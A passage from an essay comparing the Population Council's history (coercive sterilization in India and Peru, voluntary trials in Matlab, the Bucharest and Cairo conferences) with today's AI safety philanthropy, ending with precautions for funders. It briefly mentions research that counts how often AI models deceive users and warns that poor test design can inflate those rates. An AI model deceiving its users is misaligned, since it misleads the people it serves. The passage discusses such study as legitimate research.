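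The Council's leaders also had some warning. Indian officials had discussed compulsory sterilization in the 1960s, and a government task force considered it again in 1972. At a 1973 meeting of population experts in Bellagio, Italy, participants from poorer countries criticized foreign assistance as "too simple, too coercive, too narrow", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Neither the Archive Center nor Merchant records a public protest by the Council during the Emergency, though neither was looking for one. If the Council stayed silent, its silence is harder to excuse than its earlier advice, because by 1976 the coercion was already happening.

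The historian Matthew Connelly makes a broader charge, in a passage that Merchant quotes, that the agencies behind population control did not have "to answer to anyone in particular". One reply is that national elites had their own aims. Merchant herself describes middle-class Indians who promoted birth control among the poor, early programmes in Peru aimed at migrants from the countryside, and Jamaican nationalists who wanted to show they were fit to govern by limiting births among poor Black women. Another is that states did the coercing. This is especially convincing for China, where the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the one-child policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European population models in 1978.

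These replies are a good answer to the claim that American foundations caused the coercion, but a much weaker answer to Connelly's point about accountability. Indians were able to vote Gandhi out of office but had no way to remove the Council's trustees.

### What voluntary programmes achieved

The best-known test of a voluntary programme took place in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where a cholera research centre already recorded every birth and death. From October 1977, trained local women in 70 villages visited married women at home about every two weeks, offering a choice of contraceptives and help with side effects. Women in a similar number of neighbouring villages had only the ordinary government service. By 1982 fertility was about 15 percent lower in the programme villages, and the economists Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found the gap lasted until 1996. Researchers did not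 assign the villages at random, but fertility in the two areas had been similar beforehand.

In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), Pritchett argued that access to contraception explains very little of the difference in fertility between countries. He calculated that about 90 percent of it is explained by how many children women want. Mothers may say they wanted children they had not planned, so he also tried measures less open to this problem. He regarded the Matlab programme as unusually intensive and too expensive for poor governments to run nationwide.

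The two findings are compatible. Suppose women want two children in one country and five in another, and in both they have one more than they want. Desired family size then explains the whole difference between the countries. Good contraception could still reduce fertility by one child in each, but it could not bring the second country down to two. A government that insists on two must either change what people want, perhaps through girls' schooling or better child survival, or overrule them. Numerical targets are most dangerous where they exceed what people want, because staff can then meet them only by pressing people who would rather say no.

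### Bucharest and Cairo

Many delegates to the UN's World Population Conference in Bucharest in August 1974 also thought that family planning was too narrow an answer. Officers of the Council and the Ford Foundation had gone there expecting governments to agree on slowing population growth. Instead, newly independent countries and feminists attacked the draft plan, which ended up with more than 300 amendments. A majority rejected an American proposal to recommend smaller families. Karan Singh, India's health minister, declared that "development is the best contraceptive", but less than two years later his ministry told the states that they could make sterilization compulsory. Merchant notes that India and China stepped up coercion at home while rejecting population control as a substitute for a fairer world economy.

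John D. Rockefeller 3rd surprised both sides with a speech calling for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of population work and for urgent attention to the role of women. Berelson had drafted a speech for him about reducing birth rates, but Joan Dunlop, the adviser Rockefeller had hired the year before, found it far too narrow. She and Adrienne Germain, a women's health advocate, wrote the final version. Segal felt that Rockefeller had "sold them out", the Rockefeller Archive Center reports. Berelson resigned soon afterwards because of ill health, though the quarrel probably contributed. Rockefeller and Dunlop chose George Zeidenstein, a self-described feminist who had represented the Ford Foundation in Bangladesh, as the next president, against the advice of Berelson and others.

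This was a real change of course, and Rockefeller deserves credit for making it in public. The way it happened also supports Connelly's complaint. Critics in poor countries had been making similar points for years, but the Council changed direction after one adviser persuaded its founder.

At the 1994 UN conference in Cairo, delegates from 179 countries made the change official by agreeing that population policy must protect and advance women's rights. This reproductive health approach puts women's health and rights ahead of fertility targets. Pritchett argues that supporters of women's rights no longer needed alarm about population growth to justify contraception, so they could drop that argument and its embarrassing association with coercion in India and China.

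The abuses continued after the agreement. Pelras and Renk write that Peru forced about 270,000 poor indigenous women into sterilization between 1996 and 2000. Others give a similar figure for all the women sterilized in that programme, and it is not known how many of them were pressured. In India, more than a dozen women died after operations at a sterilization camp in Chhattisgarh in 2014. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reported that week that the authorities still had ambitious targets, which they now called "expected levels of achievement".

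Some of the foundations that had built the old approach helped replace it. Elkind analysed 8,103 grants that Ford, Rockefeller, MacArthur, Hewlett and Packard made between 1990 and 2005, and interviewed foundation staff. Ford, Rockefeller and MacArthur supported the campaign before Cairo and helped its activists gain access to the UN negotiations. All five later helped establish the new approach, although three resisted the movement and advanced its ideas only inadvertently. Elkind concludes that the foundations' support at critical moments was instrumental, but does not consider them the most important actors. The grant data cannot show what would have happened at Cairo without this funding.

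Foundations also hired people from the movement as programme staff. By the end of the 1970s, Germain, who had helped write Rockefeller's speech, was running Ford's population programme in Bangladesh, and the programme was funding family planning groups led by local women.

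## What the history supports as advice for AI safety funders

Open Philanthropy has paid historians to find out how earlier donors succeeded, but its published studies leave out the Population Council. *History of Philanthropy*, its list of this research, covers subjects such as the Affordable Care Act, drug safety law, marriage equality and the price of HIV drugs. The closest to the Council's work on a global danger are studies of nuclear nonproliferation and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still commissions case studies and describes their subject as "philanthropy's accomplishments".

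The funder did know about the Council. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, went through the 100 success stories in *Casebook for The Foundation* (Fleishman, Kohler and Schindler, 2007). Number 24 is the Population Council, listed under the Rockefeller Foundation and the year 1952, although the Foundation's trustees were still turning Rockefeller down then. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), Karnofsky objected that the book implicitly credited this work with the later slowdown in population growth, which he thought had stronger explanations. He also regretted that the book included no failures.

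The next year, the historian Ben Soskis surveyed the literature for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. His *GiveWell Annotated Bibliography* (Soskis 2013) summarizes dozens of works, but only the last entry mentions population control. That entry is Martin Wooster's *Great Philanthropic Mistakes*, which has a chapter on the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. Soskis thought Wooster a bit too quick to condemn but called the book helpful. By mid-2013, the funder had one book that presented the Council as a triumph and another that presented population funding as a mistake. No study on its published list weighs the two views against each other.

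Its most direct attempt to learn from history for AI safety came four years later, in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). Muehlhauser chose cases mainly for their similarity to AI risk research as of mid-2016 and for the quality of the available sources. The Casebook was one of his starting points, so the Council was among the candidates. He wrote up eight areas: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He also looked briefly at others that he does not describe. A lack of sources probably doesn't explain why the Council isn't among the eight, since Connelly's history of population control came out in 2008.

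Muehlhauser found that the obvious tools often work. Donors who want an academic field can pay for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and those who want an advocacy movement can pay for student clubs and popular media. The Hartford Foundation funded geriatrics this way, making 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would otherwise have grown much more slowly. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but warns that his other accounts are more likely to contain mistakes, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the one about the conservative legal movement.

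A greater limitation is that he studied growth, and a field can grow quickly while giving bad advice. In *GiveWell Project Review*, Soskis (2013) separates three meanings of a philanthropic programme's impact: whether it met its immediate aim, whether it did good overall, and whether government or another institution took it over. The Council did very well on the first and third. It trained the experts it wanted, and governments adopted its programmes. It is much harder to tell whether the Council did good overall, and a study of field growth would not have settled that question.

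Open Philanthropy has two looser connections to this history. Merchant's essay on how foundations drew the American government into population control appeared on HistPhil, a website about the history of philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy has paid Soskis for his work on the site. Open Philanthropy also named rooms in its San Francisco office after seven philanthropic "wins", including the pill, which the women's rights advocate Katharine McCormick largely funded (Budiman 2024, *Seven Philanthropic Wins*). Budiman praises the pill as "user-controlled" and does not mention the Council or coercion. The choice is defensible because the pill does not raise the removal problem that the Council's IUDs did.

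### Rockefeller's other field

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is a useful comparison because John D. Rockefeller 3rd funded it too. The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened in 1969, the same year Berelson's review of population measures came out. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the center's main individual backers were Rockefeller and Elizabeth Dollard, and it also received money from the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities.

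American doctors had long been the presumed authorities on medical ethics, but their national association left each doctor to interpret its principles. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions, and these bioethicists were ready when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, the share requiring one had risen to 84 percent.

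Muehlhauser estimates that donors and other early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics by the end of the 1970s. He thinks they probably played a major role, but takes no position on whether the result was good. He quotes the historian Robert Baker, who argues that bioethics filled a vacuum in authority over medical ethics. In Europe, where medical societies kept that authority, bioethicists remained second-tier, so money alone would probably not have been enough. AI companies employ safety researchers and write their own safety policies, so they have not left a similar vacuum, and outside experts may find it harder to become the authorities.

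The methods were much the same as in the population field, but the advice was aimed at different people. Bioethicists mostly told doctors and researchers what they could not do to patients, and respect for the patient's autonomy became one of the principles medical students learned. Population experts told governments how to get poor families to have fewer children. Muehlhauser does not make this comparison, but it suggests that funders of AI safety might ask whose behaviour the experts they train will seek to restrict.

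### The case for following the Council

An AI safety funder who admires the Council could argue as follows:

1. Rapid population growth was a serious global problem that governments neglected.
2. A few donors paid for experts and contraceptives before governments would.
3. Governments later used both, and many people were better off.
4. AI is a similar problem at a similar stage, so donors should build the field now.

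The Council was right about population growth but overstated the economic harm. Advocates of AI safety could make the same mistake. Evidence that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable does not by itself show that people will lose control of them, so a funder needs separate evidence for that.

AI researchers can get evidence more easily than Coale and Hoover could. Nobody could rerun India's economy with fewer births, but a researcher can run the same AI model thousands of times, change one instruction, and count how often it deceives the user. Still, a test of this year's model is only indirect evidence about a more capable one. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the movement's concerns may be borne out only in the future, which leaves funders with little feedback on whether their strategy works. Poor test design can also mislead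 funders. A scenario that gives a model an obvious reason to lie may inflate the measured rate of deception, much as the leading question in Taiwan's KAP survey inflated its result.

The claim that AI safety is neglected was stronger in 2016 than it is now. Campos and Schiff describe a movement that went from niche to mainstream in the 2020s, with members in leading AI laboratories and concepts that reached government, including the American AI Safety Institute. By 2026 AI safety looks more like population studies in the mid-1960s, when governments had begun to listen, than in 1952. This weakens the case for starting a field from nothing. It also makes bad advice more dangerous, because a government that acts on it can do far more harm than a foundation.

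Governments may also be slower to adopt AI safety than they were to adopt family planning, because strict limits on AI would cost some powerful companies a great deal. Population control cost American companies little and suited the US government's Cold War aims. Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism spread partly because its policies benefited big business and the wealthy, and he doubts that its advocates' methods would work as well for ideas without such backers.

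The third step is most secure where people could freely accept or refuse what the donors had paid for, as in the Matlab villages. Research that helps a developer find out whether its model is deceptive is similar, because the developer can decide whether to use the research.

### The case against

A critic could use the same history to argue that:

1. Wealthy donors were alarmed about population first, and then paid for research that supported the alarm.
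2. The research made a political choice look like a scientific finding.
3. Governments acted on it against people who had had no say.
4. AI safety money also comes from a few alarmed donors, so it may do similar harm.

Merchant argues for the first two claims in the case of population. In her account, private funding protected population control from religious objections at home and charges of imperialism abroad. The American government lacked that protection, so advocates appealed to science instead. She argues that the 1963 Academy report turned a political issue into a scientific one. Her argument would apply to AI if officials treated a finding about what a model can do as settling who may build one. The finding would be relevant, but officials would still have to weigh the risk against the benefits and decide who should bear the burden.

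Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, criticizes the donors more harshly. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with money and careers, has strongly influenced AI safety. Gleiberman argues that the movement's agenda reflects the financial interests of technology billionaires who invest in AI, as well as its founders' transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. On this view, warnings about AI are a kind of inoculation, in which people admit a technology's dangers early to protect the project of building it.

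AI safety work has had ties to AI investors. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organizations to work on AI extinction risk, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel. Thiel was the lead donor to Yudkowsky's organization and became DeepMind's first investor. But an investor in AI would usually lose money if governments strictly limited it, so financial interest better explains safety work that lets development continue than it explains calls to stop development.

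The two works also interpret the movement's early history differently. Yudkowsky's organization began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up advanced AI, and turned to its dangers in 2005. Campos and Schiff say it changed because its staff realized that a superintelligent system could cause human extinction. Gleiberman regards the emphasis on safety as rebranding, and cites a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised others to stress safety to win public support. That paper is evidence that one prominent transhumanist saw the tactical advantage, but not that Yudkowsky's group was insincere. The danger could also be real whatever the group's motives, just as the population was growing as fast as Hugh Moore said, even though his motive was to stop communism.

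The comparison is weaker on who would bear the restrictions. During the Emergency, officials pressured poor men who could lose their homes if they refused sterilization. A limit on training large AI models would fall first on companies with lawyers and lobbyists. Without restrictions, a company could also release a dangerous system and put people at risk without their consent. But the closest parallel to the Council's position is export controls, which Campos and Schiff include among the policies the movement has encouraged. These restrict what people in other countries can buy, and those people cannot vote out the government that imposes them.

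Another similarity is the size of the claimed stakes. Gleiberman discusses a 2003 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, should give priority to preventing disasters that would rule out such a future. If a policy cut the chance of losing 10²⁹ lives by one in a billion billion, its expected benefit would be 100 billion lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive. An official who accepted this calculation and weighed ethics as Berelson did could justify almost anything. A funder can worry about AI without relying on such calculations, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today.

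### Experts or a mass movement

Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project focused on technical problems. They think it could learn from movements like those on climate change and animal welfare, whose advocates framed their causes early on as social problems. They also report the criticism that the field is close to a monoculture, and that only a minority of the people at two of its founding institutes had a background in technical AI research.

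The cases in Muehlhauser's report suggest that publicity can also harm a field. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) appealed to the public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom then worked to exclude them. Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much this slowed either field, since the advocates' ideas may not be feasible. Environmentalism, by contrast, grew largely through small donors and local groups, and still won major laws.

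Judging by Ehrlich's best-seller, a larger audience would not have made the population field more accurate. But the delegates at Bucharest, unlike Ehrlich's readers, could amend the plan. A mass movement for AI safety would be similarly valuable if it let people block bad policies, and less valuable if it only spread the donors' alarm.

### Precautions for funders

Several precautions seem reasonable. They are inferences from the population case, though Soskis and Muehlhauser support some of them.

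Funders should pay for criticism of their central claims. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticized nearly the whole conservative legal movement, and several foundations then moved their money. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relies on, considers this honesty one of the movement's main lessons. But Horowitz shared his patrons' goals and advised them on how to achieve them. The Council needed an economist with the time and money to find out whether Coale and Hoover were wrong. An AI safety funder could give sceptics long grants and the right to publish whatever they find.

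Research also needs some distance from advocacy. The Council sent the 1958 study to heads of state to encourage them to start family planning programmes, and it had a stake in the Academy report too. A funder could let an independent body choose the reviewers and keep its own staff and grantees off the panel. This would exclude some of the best-informed people as reviewers, but they could still give evidence.

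A funder should decide early, before the danger seems most urgent, which methods it will not support. A general commitment to voluntary programmes, like the Council's, leaves staff without guidance when a government they advise starts using force. A written policy could name unacceptable measures, such as mass surveillance of ordinary computer users, and commit the funder to stop advising any government that adopts them and to object publicly.

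The people affected should have some power over the grants. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the Ford and Council officers who went to Bucharest were all men. Consulting women would have helped, but the officers could have ignored what the women said. An AI safety funder that supports export controls could give people from the affected countries votes on its grant committee.

Finally, donors should plan for what happens after a government takes over. Soskis found that histories of philanthropy rarely examine how governments carry out the programmes that foundations start. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Ford gave the Council $94 million over its first 23 years. By 1972 USAID was spending more than that on population in a single year, so the foundations could no longer control the work by withholding grants. The Council also came to depend on public money. The Philanthropy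 Roundtable reports that governments supplied 69 percent of its $75 million in grant revenue in 2014. An organization that relies on governments for money may hesitate to criticize them.

A funder could therefore set aside money for independent monitors before a policy passes, and press for a law that expires unless legislators renew it. In India, monitors could have visited the clinics in the 1960s, when officials introduced the targets, and asked whether women could have their IUDs removed on request.
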